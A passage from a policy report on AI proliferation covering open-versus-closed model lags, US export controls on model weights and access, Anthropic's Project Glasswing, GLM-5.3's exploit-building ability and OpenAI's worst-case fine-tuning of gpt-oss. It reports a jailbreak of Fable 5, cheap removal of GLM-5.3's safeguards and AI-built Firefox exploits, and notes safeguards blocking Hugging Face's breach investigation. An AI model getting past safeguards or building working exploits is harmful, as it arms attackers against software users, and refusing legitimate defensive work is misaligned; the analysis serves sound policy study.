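The timing of the theft matters as much as the lag. With a 4-month lag, if the thief in the first example steals the weights at month 3 instead of month 1, the theft brings access forward by only one month. A theft after month 4 doesn't bring access forward. Security that is ready only several months after a model is finished therefore misses most of the period in which it could delay the spread of that model's abilities.

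The calculation assumes that open developers keep publishing. If they stopped, $L$ would grow, and preventing a theft would gain more time. Even a stop in one country could make a difference. The best American open-weight model in December 2026 was Amazon's Ergo, which Raschka puts 177 days behind the closed frontier, compared with 93 days for China's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Without the Chinese models, the lag on this index would have been nearly twice as long.

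It also assumes that the lag is the same for the dangerous ability as for the abilities in the tests. Several groups have checked this directly for hacking, but AISI warns against extending its results to other abilities. CAISI's biology tests of GLM-5.2 measured how often and in how much detail the model answered sensitive questions, not whether its answers were correct. A lag of 4 or 6.5 months for help with biological weapons would therefore be a guess.

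Models with equal test scores may not be equally useful, either. Kimi K3 scored higher than Fable 5 on the tests that Cloutier and colleagues chose, but they preferred Fable for their daily work. They attribute this largely to the limits of benchmarks and partly to Anthropic's better tools, which a thief would not get with the weights. If criminals had the same experience, the real $L$ would be longer than the measured one.

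The thief also needs hardware that can run the model. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer graphics chips matched the frontier within a year. Someone with only a gaming PC may therefore have to wait up to a year for a given ability, well beyond the 4 or 6.5 months in the example. Stealing frontier weights would not shorten that wait, because they would not fit on the PC.

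## Two US attempts to control closed models as exports

A government can also require a licence before anyone sends a technology abroad, as the United States did with encryption in the 1990s. The United States has tried this twice with closed AI models. In January 2025 the Commerce Department put the weights of the most heavily trained models on its list of controlled exports, but it never enforced the rule. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using two models, although customers never receive the weights. It withdrew that order after 18 days.

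### Category 4E091

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2025), in *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, created an export category called 4E091 for the weights of closed models trained with more than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations. That threshold was about two and a half times the $4 \times 10^{25}$ operations that Ho estimates OpenAI's o1 took. The bureau feared that such models would help people without specialist training make chemical or biological weapons, and would support cyberattacks, military intelligence and mass surveillance. The White House fact sheet *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) added a reason more to do with staying ahead, which was that the government wanted the world's AI to run "on American rails".

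A company needed a licence to send controlled weights abroad. Firms from approved countries could receive them without one, subject to conditions on secure storage. The Bureau of Industry and Security also claimed authority over weights made in other countries if the developer had used chips subject to US export controls. A foreign company that trained a large closed model on Nvidia chips might therefore have needed an American licence to send it to a third country.

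The category excluded all published weights, meaning those that anyone could get and pass on without restriction. A company therefore needed permission to send its model's weights to a customer in Brazil, but not to publish them. The bureau excluded published weights because it judged that the economic and social benefits of open-weight models outweighed their risks for the time being. NTIA had also advised the government to monitor open-weight models, including how far they trailed closed ones, and to reconsider if the risks passed set thresholds.

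At the time, the exclusion gave away little. The largest well-known open-weight model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, had taken about $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ operations, well under the threshold. A company that had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a bigger model also had a commercial reason not to publish it. (The exclusion extended to models that people built from published weights, as long as the further training took no more than $10^{25}$ operations or a tenth of the original training, whichever was larger.)

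The bureau also left out closed models that were less powerful than the best published one. It reasoned that nobody who wanted to threaten the United States would bother to steal or smuggle a closed model if they could download a better one. In symbols, a closed model trained with $C$ operations needed a licence at time $t$ only if

$$C > 10^{26} \quad \text{and} \quad P > P_{\text{open}}(t),$$

where $P$ is the model's power and $P_{\text{open}}(t)$ is the power of the best model that anyone has published by then. $C$ is fixed once training ends, but $P_{\text{open}}$ rises whenever somebody publishes a stronger model. A company in Beijing or Paris could therefore lift the American controls on an American model just by publishing a better one. At the average lag of four months that Epoch AI measured in early 2026, each new frontier model would have stayed under control for about four months.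 The newest models would always have been covered, since the leading companies keep releasing them.

This provision makes sense for preventing misuse, but it is hard to apply when models have different strengths. An official who judged Kimi K3 by Moonshot's own benchmarks, none of which tested hacking, might have called it more powerful than Claude Opus 4.8. That would have exempted Opus 4.8 from control even if it was better at hacking.

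Ranking models by their training operations would not have solved the problem. DeepSeek published R1 a week after the bureau issued the rule. R1 was far better at mathematics than Llama 3.1 405B, though by Ho's estimate its training took about $4 \times 10^{24}$ operations, roughly a tenth as many. That estimate is also only 1/25 of the rule's threshold, so the rule would not have covered R1 even if R1 had been an American model with closed weights.

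Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days before the deadline, the Commerce Department under President Trump announced that it would not enforce the rule, which it called "ill-conceived and counterproductive". But the text stayed in the regulations. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision from Congress's auditing office, concluded in May 2026 that the rule was still legally in effect, although the department was acting as if it had already been repealed.

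The formal repeal came on 19 November 2026 in a new rule on chips, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). A law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), confirms that the repeal removed category 4E091.

### The order of 12 June 2026

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, by the law professor Rozenshtein (2026), reports that Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. The letter required a licence before any foreign national could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, the company's newest and most powerful models. This included foreigners inside the United States, even Anthropic's employees, unless they were permanent residents. The stated reason was espionage. *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (Kim, 2026)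 cites a Reuters report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was concerned about military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia exploiting the models.

Anthropic could not reliably tell which of its users were foreign, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone, Americans included.

The dispute had begun with a jailbreak. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, reports that a researcher at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and that Amazon's chief executive passed the finding to the government. (Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing.) David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said the jailbreak could produce a working cyberweapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was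 narrow, that it had turned up only a few minor vulnerabilities, and that other public models, including GPT-5.5, had the same weakness.

Outsiders had little information. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, mentions a security researcher who had seen the work and regarded it as defensive research, and a single-source report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might distil it. Anthropic says nobody in the government raised this with it. DefenseMirror's *Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company called the order a misunderstanding but agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a process set out in law.

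While both models were off, Z.ai released GLM-5.2. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) dates the release to 13 June, the day after the order, while other accounts give 16 June. Z.ai most likely began offering the model to its own customers on the 13th and published the weights on the 16th. Moonshot left a similar gap a month later, launching Kimi K3 eleven days before publishing its weights (Keenable, *Thirteen open-weight models over 30B now ship permissively*, 2026). On either date, people could download GLM-5.2 within four days of the order, under a licence that allows almost any use.

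Graylin and Rosenwasser see the release as a response to the order, and Z.ai did advertise GLM-5.2 as a model without borders. But a model of that size takes a long time to train, so the order could have affected at most the timing and marketing of the release.

GLM-5.2 was only a partial substitute for the Claude models. OpenRouter's *The Open Weight Models that Matter* (2026) puts it about 5 points below Fable 5 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which is close enough for many office tasks. But it was only about as good as Claude Opus 4.6 at hacking, and worse on long break-ins, so an attacker who had lost access to Mythos 5 could not continue as before by switching to GLM-5.2.

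On 26 June Lutnick let a list of trusted companies and government agencies use Mythos 5 again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. He wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for them. Cyber Security News (2026) reports that he dropped the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, which left Anthropic free to make them available to everyone again.

### Is using a model an export?

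The department had acted through an "is informed" letter, which notifies a company that it needs a licence for certain transactions and takes effect at once, without public consultation. The department had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but Just Security calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented.

Under export law, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains this rule, known as the deemed export rule. Letting a foreign engineer at Anthropic handle the weights is probably a deemed export, because someone who has the weights has the model, whereas a customer receives only the model's answers.

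The government has two main ways to argue that this is still an export. It could say that access amounts to possession because foreign companies can distil the model, as Anthropic had complained four months earlier. Or it could treat the model's answers as the export. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use other controlled items, which include some tools for cyberattacks. If Mythos 5 explains to a foreigner how to build such a tool, Anthropic has arguably sent controlled technology abroad.

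The distillation argument conflicts with the bureau's past decisions. In 2016 the bureau stated that the mere ability to access a technology is not a release, because a release has to reveal something. Under the regulations, giving a foreigner in the United States a program's object code, the form a computer runs, is not a deemed export, even though an expert can laboriously work out much of the source code from it. Distillation is similarly laborious, and it produces an imitation of the model rather than the model itself.

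The bureau had also advised in 2009 that renting out computing power over the internet was not subject to export controls, and it confirmed this view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). It likewise held that a company exports nothing when foreigners use a program on its American server, provided they cannot download it and receive no code or controlled technology. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. Rozenshtein takes the bill as a sign that existing law did not clearly cover such use.

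The argument about answers seems stronger, since the user does receive them. But it would support a narrower order than the one Anthropic got. The department would have to name the controlled items that the answers help to build, and the letter named only the two models. Rozenshtein thinks a ban on all foreign use could be justified only if Anthropic's filters failed to stop the dangerous answers, and the two sides disagreed about whether they did.

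The letter's legal basis did not fit its scope very well either. The letter applied to every foreigner, but it cited a regulation on military intelligence users from particular countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. It also cited a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. That power is a better match, but the department would still have to show that using a model is an export.

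*Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers whether the department could have avoided the problem by giving the models their own export category, and treats 4E091 as already rescinded. Under GAO's interpretation, 4E091 was still in force on the day of the order. But it would have been of little use, because it applied to weights, which Anthropic's customers did not have.

On 23 June the company Legion Legaltech sued the government, partly on the grounds that access to a hosted model is not a release of technology. A week later the department lifted the order. Its November rule requires licences for chips that go into data centres serving Chinese companies, but according to Wiley it only narrows the bureau's old position on remote use. It therefore remains unsettled whether a foreigner who asks an American model a question is receiving an export.

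### What each control could reach

The January 2025 rule controlled the file containing a model's weights, while the June 2026 order controlled access to the model's capabilities. The table compares how each would treat the same events.

| Event | January 2025 rule, if enforced | June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic copies a frontier model's weights to a data centre abroad | Licence needed, with exceptions for approved countries | Licence needed for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
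| A foreigner uses the model over the internet | Not covered | Licence needed |
| A competitor distils the model through foreign accounts | Not covered | Licence needed for the access |
| A Chinese company publishes the weights of its own model | Not covered | Not covered |

Neither measure would physically prevent theft, since a thief would not apply for a licence. The January 2025 rule would have helped against theft indirectly, by keeping weights out of poorly secured foreign data centres. The June 2026 order could do more against distillation, but mainly because Anthropic switched the models off. A licence requirement alone would hardly have discouraged companies that were already using fraudulent accounts.

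Neither measure applied to GLM-5.2. The January 2025 rule covered some foreign-made weights but exempted any that were published. The June 2026 order applied to two named models from one company. The US government could try to forbid its own citizens to publish weights, at the risk of another court case like Bernstein's over encryption code. It has no such power over a company in Beijing.

In August, the Trump administration previewed its next measure, a framework for voluntary government reviews of advanced models. It had the same limit, because it exempted open-weight models. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reports that officials told companies they were considering whether to include open-weight models.

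Hoefer describes two theories of when a government should step in. The first is that it should act only when a model lets an adversary do something new, and the second is that it should act whenever a model has a sensitive ability, even if other available models have it too. The January 2025 rule followed the first theory, since it exempted closed models that were weaker than published ones. In June 2026 the department seemed closer to the second. Anthropic protested that other models could do the same things, and on 15 June Rozenshtein wrote that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict those models.

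Hoefer thinks both theories have serious arguments behind them. Controlling an ability that everyone already has hurts American companies and their customers without any benefit. But nobody can take an ability back once it has spread, and a government that waits for proof that a model is uniquely dangerous may act too late. He adds that comparing a new model with everything else in the world takes expertise that officials may lack, so they may start restricting any sensitive ability because that is easier to administer.

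### How much time they could buy

The case for controlling weights is that it addresses a real security weakness while placing little burden on companies. Those that serve customers from American data centres would hardly be affected. Those that want copies of a frontier model abroad would have to choose secure sites, and using fewer sites would give thieves fewer places to steal from. Companies also had four months' notice to plan for the rule and were invited to comment on it.

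If the rule prevented a theft, it would gain the public the same few months as any other security measure. It would gain nothing if the company would never have sent the weights to an insecure place. Nobody ever enforced the rule, so nobody knows how often it would have made a difference.

The order's advantage was speed. The government believed a model already in use had a dangerous flaw, and the model was offline the same night. If Sacks was right about the jailbreak, the shutdown kept a cyberweapon away from attackers while the two sides worked out better safeguards. Controls on weights could not have done this, because the attackers would have used the model as ordinary customers.

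The order could have kept Mythos 5's level of hacking skill from attackers for at most 145 days. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which roughly matched Mythos 5 in AISI's simulated break-ins, on 4 November 2026, 145 days after the order. To reach that limit, the department would have had to keep both models offline until then, with no other company offering the same level of skill in the meantime. The order actually lasted 18 days, about an eighth of that time. If Anthropic was right that people could get the same results from GPT-5.5, the order did nothing to limit hacking even during those 18 days.

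Defenders also lost access to the models. For the first two weeks, a bank or a hospital could not use Mythos 5 to look for flaws in its own software. Rozenshtein points out that the ban may also have shut out some of the engineers needed to fix the safeguards. Graylin and Rosenwasser note that up to 70 per cent of the technical staff at leading American AI companies were born abroad. Many of them are now citizens or permanent residents, so the order would have affected a smaller share, but a lasting ban would have made it much harder to hire new foreign staff.

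Graylin and Rosenwasser also argue that foreign customers learned from the order not to depend on American models. Sakana, a Japanese company, advertised its new model as free from the risk of export controls, and even the American defence contractor Palantir recommended open-weight models to customers who wanted to stay in control. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, Chinese open-weight models accounted for less than 2 per cent of traffic in late 2024 and about 61 per cent of usage among the top models in 2026.

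Most of that rise must have come before the order, and OpenRouter's customers switch models more easily than most, so the figures are a poor measure of the order's effect. But if the order did push customers towards open-weight models, it gave Chinese developers more reason to publish them.

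## Claude Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3: what withholding a model gained

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build working attacks on software by itself. The company chose to give it only to selected defenders, two months before the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to restrict its models. On 28 August, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which came close to Mythos Preview at building such attacks in Anthropic's tests. Defenders therefore had 143 days to use Mythos Preview before anyone could download a model with similar ability.

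### Project Glasswing

To attack a program, an attacker usually finds a flaw, or vulnerability, and then builds an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to do something the program's makers never intended, such as reading private files. Building exploits has traditionally taken rarer expertise than finding flaws. Fasano and colleagues describe Mythos Preview as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. It was also the first to complete both of AISI's simulated break-ins.

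*Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) reports that Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview off the market and started Project Glasswing, which lets organisations use the model for defence. The first partners were mostly companies that maintain widely used software, so that they could repair their own code. The Cloud Security Alliance counts twelve large technology companies among the first partners and says about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries joined later.

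Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, explains that Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model. Besides guarding the weights, Anthropic withheld the model from ordinary customers, so they could not jailbreak or distil it.

The strictest phase was short. By 12 June, when the export order arrived, Anthropic was already offering two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. News reports often call both Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview "Mythos", but they are different models. scaling01 considered Fable 5 about as able as Mythos Preview. From then on, except while the order was in force, criminals could sign up for a model of roughly this ability, and Anthropic had to rely on its safeguards to prevent misuse.

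Other companies were catching up as well. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that by 23 June OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber outperformed Mythos 5 on important benchmarks. But OpenAI also kept the weights private and could decide who used the model.

### Z.ai holds back its weights for two weeks

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on Friday 14 August and said it would wait two weeks before publishing the weights. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that the company wanted to test the model and strengthen its safeguards, and gave selected security partners early access. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, said he knew of no Chinese lab that had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026).

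Z.ai's restriction was temporary from the start. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts it with the approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models that are best at hacking. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people used or changed GLM-5.3 after publication.

The weights appeared on 28 August. Reports disagree about the model's size and licence. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, lists 753 billion parameters, while eWeek gives 700 billion. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) explains that the licence resembles the permissive MIT licence but has an extra condition. A company that sells access to models must pass a security review by Z.ai before using the model commercially if it and its affiliates take in more than $10 billion in twelve months. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash, with 320 billion parameters, has an MIT licence, which probably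 explains the disagreement about the licence.

GLM-5.3 is also easier to run than Kimi K3. The full file is about 1.5 terabytes, but KIberblick points out that a compressed version of 467 gigabytes would just fit into the memory of a Mac that costs a little over €10,000. Compression makes the model somewhat worse. KIberblick thinks the release helps attackers less than the headlines suggest, because anyone who can afford that hardware could already have paid $20 for a hosted model. Attackers could indeed already get access that way, but the host could ban them, which Z.ai can't do to someone running the model on their own Mac.

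GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, so its new hacking skill came entirely from post-training. The model card says this skill developed faster than Z.ai had expected, although Axios reports that the company had deliberately let the model practise hacking tasks. GLM-5.2's weights had been on the internet since June, so a group with enough chips and good practice tasks could have tried to train a similar hacking model from them without waiting for Z.ai. Holding back GLM-5.3's weights delayed only people who couldn't do that training themselves, though that probably includes most criminals.

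### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Z.ai's model card gives results on three hacking benchmarks. CyberGym has 1,507 tasks and tests whether a model can find known flaws. ExploitBench tests how far a model gets towards exploiting 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google Chrome that runs code from web pages. ExploitGym has 869 tasks and counts how many exploits a model completes within a time limit.

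| Model | CyberGym (per cent) | ExploitBench (per cent) | ExploitGym (tasks solved, six-hour limit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 77.2 | 24.4 | 39 |
| GLM-5.3 | 84.5 | 54.4 | 130 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.1 | 40.0 | 120 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.8 | 78.0 | 247 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.6 | 76.5 | 293 |

GLM-5.3 was about as good as the best closed models at finding flaws. Its lead of less than one point could easily be chance, since each model's score has a standard error of about 0.9 points. It was clearly worse at exploiting flaws, solving about half as many ExploitGym tasks as Fable 5, but its result was more than triple that of GLM-5.2 two months earlier.

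A high CyberGym score doesn't mean a model will find many new flaws. *GLM-5.3* (noze, 2026) cites the paper that introduced the benchmark, in which models caused 759 crashes, from which people could confirm only nine previously unknown flaws.

eWeek attributes the Claude scores to Mythos 5, but Z.ai's card labels them "Fable 5 (w/ fallback)". This presumably means that another model took over when Fable's safeguards blocked a request, so Mythos 5 might have done better. Mythos Preview is not on the card at all.

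Anthropic did compare GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, and Mythos Preview in 56. These rates, 12.2 and 13.7 per cent, are much lower than the scores in the table because Anthropic counted only complete exploits, while Z.ai gave partial credit. The difference between the two models is 1.5 percentage points. If all the attempts were independent, the standard error of that difference would be

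$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.129 \times 0.871}{410}} \approx 0.023,$$

or 2.3 points, so the test cannot tell which model is better. The real uncertainty is larger still, because many attempts were at the same flaws. In a second test, on other open-source programs, GLM-5.3 took full control in 4 per cent of tasks and Mythos Preview in 6 per cent. GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 never managed it.

Z.ai had therefore roughly matched Anthropic's April model at building exploits but was still well behind the models Anthropic released in June. This agrees fairly well with Barry's estimate of a six-to-seven-month lag.

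### Two assessments in September

On 17 September the US government's CAISI published an assessment of GLM-5.3. Fasano and colleagues quote its conclusion that no other open-weight model was as capable at hacking. Anthropic's own analysis, published twelve days later, found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of attempts, depending on the test, and never worked against Claude models with their safeguards switched on. Z.ai's two-week delay had not made the model hard to misuse.

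Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result because GLM-5.3 is a free competitor to Claude, and evidence that open-weight models are dangerous could lead to restrictions on Anthropic's rivals. Anthropic's staff also produced the figures for how often the safeguards failed.

The claim about the model's ability has better support. Besides CAISI, Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The security company Irregular gave the model 13 attack scenarios, each with several interdependent stages. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that it completed three at least once, Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. GLM-5.3 refused none of the scenarios, which fits Anthropic's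 finding that the model's safeguards are weak. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) adds that it still trailed the leading models.

When Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that researchers had planted in open-source programs, code the model had memorised in training contributed to about 80 per cent of the successful runs examined. A model that has memorised the original program can more easily spot what was changed. Closed models also use memorised code, so this may not affect the ranking much, but it could make all the models look better at finding new flaws than they are.

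The exact failure rate of GLM-5.3's safeguards hardly matters to a determined attacker, because anyone who runs the model themselves can remove the safeguards for about $1,200, by Vonk's estimate. Better safeguards would mainly have hindered people who used the model through Z.ai or another host.

### What GLM-5.3 could do to Firefox

Researchers at Epoch AI tested GLM-5.3 on a realistic target. When Firefox's developers fix a flaw, they publish the repaired code before most users receive the update, leaving a period called the patch gap. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) explains that anyone who works out what a published fix was for can attack users who don't have it yet.

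GLM-5.3 built a web page that could read files, including saved passwords, on the computer of anyone who opened it in Firefox. It succeeded against all six Firefox releases current between 17 September and 26 October, according to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026). Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing. *GLM 5.3 превращает исправления в уязвимости* (2026) reports that the model needed between 12 and 48 hours, and that a similar attempt on Chrome failed although the researchers spent about $100,000. Epoch AI informed Firefox's maker, Mozilla, which fixed the problem on 27 October.

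This result is awkward for Project Glasswing because Mozilla had made unusually good use of Mythos Preview. Mozilla had used it to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6's help for Firefox 148. A few months later, an attacker could still have broken into the browser using a free model and $1,000.

More fixes also give attackers more clues about flaws they can exploit, unless the updates reach users faster. Anthropic had seen the same danger with its own model, which built working exploits from 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes. The head start could allow time for finding and repairing flaws, but it did not change how long Firefox users waited for each update.

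Nathan Lambert points out in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) that an exploit is only one stage of an attack. A criminal would also have to get people to visit the page and then make money from the stolen files. But criminals know how to do both, so the cost of the exploit may often have been what held them back.

### What defenders did with the head start

By 22 May, 45 days after the announcement, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities that they rated high or critical. Several partners told Anthropic they were finding flaws over ten times faster than before. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 flaws in its own systems, 400 of them high or critical.

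It is less clear how many of these flaws were fixed, because Anthropic's update gives no total for its partners. It gives more detail about the more than 1,000 open-source projects that Anthropic scanned itself.

| High or critical flaws in open-source projects, 22 May | Number |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by security experts | 1,752 |
| Confirmed by them as real flaws | 1,587 |
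| Confirmed by them as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to the projects | 530 |
| Repaired | 75 |

(The 530 reports include 175 that no expert had checked, because some projects asked to receive reports directly.)

Only 14 per cent of the reported flaws had been repaired, and the share was lower when flaws of every severity were counted. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, quotes figures of 1,596 reported flaws in 281 projects, of which 97 had patches. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complains that developers had patched almost nothing and that Anthropic asks for trust while withholding the details.

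The Cloud Security Alliance divides the 97 patches by all 10,000 discoveries and gets a patch rate of less than 1 per cent. This understates the share repaired, because the 10,000 include flaws that partners found in their own software and could repair without telling Anthropic. Mozilla alone made 271 repairs, more than the 97 patches the Alliance counts.

The count also came early. Researchers normally give developers 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it, and Anthropic expected many more patches within that period. For the last flaws it had reported by 22 May, the 90 days ended around 20 August, just over a week before GLM-5.3's weights came out. If the projects kept to the usual schedule, they had time to fix most of those flaws before the release.

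The unreported flaws are a bigger worry. At the confirmation rate so far, Anthropic expected about 3,900 of the 6,202 to prove high or critical. If it had kept reporting at the average rate of those first 45 days, the total by 28 August would have been

$$530 + 98 \times \frac{530}{45} \approx 1{,}700,$$

less than half of what it expected to confirm. This may be generous, since Anthropic's staff had been using the model since February and had probably found some of the 530 before April. But the company may also have sped up. In September it was still citing the May figure for flaws found, which doesn't tell us how many remained open.

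Anthropic could not simply have sent the reports faster. Someone has to reproduce each flaw, check whether a fix exists and write a report, and then a volunteer often has to write the repair. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. Some volunteers asked Anthropic to slow down because they already faced a flood of poor AI-written reports. Companies repairing their own code moved faster, using Claude Opus 4.7, an ordinary public model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

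Some of the repairs were clearly valuable. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library on billions of devices, that would have let an attacker run a convincing copy of a bank's website. The developers fixed it before GLM-5.3 existed. If a thief had posted Mythos Preview's weights in April, criminals could have searched for such flaws at the same time as defenders.

Defenders may have been able to do much of Glasswing's work with public models, as the patches written with Opus 4.7 suggest. Schneier denies that Mythos Preview is better than other models at finding flaws, and Axios notes that researchers can find many of the same flaws without it. But Anthropic withheld the model mainly because it could also build exploits, and the evidence on that point, from AISI and the benchmarks, is much stronger. Attackers would have gained more from Mythos Preview than from the models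 they already had, even if defenders gained less than Anthropic says.

### Defenders who needed an open model

Restricted access can also leave defenders without help. Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, suffered a breach in the summer of 2026 that involved OpenAI's models. Axios reports that Hugging Face tried to investigate with leading American models, but their safeguards blocked the requests, so it used GLM-5.2 instead.

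Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can help fend off millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* quotes a critic who calls this overstated. Still, the case shows that safeguards cannot always tell someone studying an attack from someone planning one. Anthropic's programme for verified security professionals lifts some of the restrictions, but a victim who hasn't signed up may not have time to do so during a breach.

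The same open models can also help find flaws. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, it said its models had already found 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, including the Linux kernel. It also offered to scan other projects' code. These discoveries add to the same backlog of unrepaired flaws as Anthropic's.

An article in Lawfare concludes that governments should worry less about guardrails and export bans, and prepare for a time when everyone has a model like Mythos 5 on their desk. It calls the attempt to keep such models from bad actors unwinnable. The slow repairs after April support the advice to invest in defence, but they also make the months before a capability becomes public more valuable for repairing software.

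### Real attacks, and Lambert's second thoughts

There is little public evidence of serious attacks using GLM-5.3. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that as of 6 October, more than five weeks after the weights were released, nobody had publicly attributed one to the model. In August, before that release, researchers at the security company Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents against Taiwan's government. An open-source agent is a program that directs a model, and the model itself may be closed.

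So many critical flaws were disclosed in October that some people called it "Black October". They included flaws in PHP, the programming language used by a large share of the world's websites. Lambert cites a Wall Street Journal report that security incident responders were under strain. But a disclosure doesn't show that criminals used the flaw or that an open-weight model was involved.

A lack of known attacks is only weak evidence that there were none. No provider monitors someone who runs GLM-5.3 on their own computer, and a victim may never learn whether a model wrote the exploit, or which model it was.

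Early in October Lambert had argued that if Mythos Preview's weights had leaked in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". He expected more security incidents but no sudden collapse. His evidence was that GLM-5.3 had reached a similar level and little had visibly changed. He thought prominent people, such as the podcast host Rob Wiblin, had exaggerated the danger. Wiblin had said that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals got hold of Mythos Preview.

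Lambert returned to the question on 30 October, after the wave of disclosures and Epoch AI's Firefox study. He still largely agreed with his earlier post but was nervous about it, and was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word. He now expected the software industry to go through an expensive and difficult change in how it works, and he gave more credit to people in AI safety who had predicted a period of instability rather than a catastrophe.

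Another problem with Lambert's original argument is that GLM-5.3 came out after defenders had spent 143 days using Mythos Preview to look for flaws, and after Mozilla and others had repaired hundreds of them. Those flaws were still open in April, so the quiet weeks after GLM-5.3's release don't show what would have happened if criminals had got the same ability then.

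## OpenAI's gpt-oss: judging a release against models already published

Because nobody can take back published weights, a developer has to judge the danger before publishing. In August 2025 OpenAI published two open-weight reasoning models called gpt-oss. It had first trained a version of the larger one to be as dangerous as possible, and compared that version with its closed model o3 and with open-weight models already available to download. The dangerous version did no better than o3 overall and was at most slightly ahead of the other open-weight models. These results contributed to the decision to publish.

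Far more people can run gpt-oss than Kimi K3. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger model has 117 billion parameters and fits on a single data-centre chip, while the smaller one needs only 16 gigabytes of memory.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

Developers of open-weight models had mostly reported how often a model refused harmful requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) object that refusal rates describe only the published version, which a determined attacker would modify. They therefore took the attacker's role themselves, assuming an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could train gpt-oss further but could not build such a model from scratch.

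OpenAI first used reinforcement learning to reward gpt-oss for complying with harmful requests. Refusals fell almost to zero, and the model kept its general abilities. OpenAI then trained one version on biology, with a web browser and material from experts, and another on puzzles from hacking competitions.

The biology version became good at answering written questions but was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's own tests and lower on the others. On four further tests from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, the two models were about level on average, though OpenAI says SecureBio found o3 more reliable and thorough overall. OpenAI had already placed o3 below its "High" level, at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

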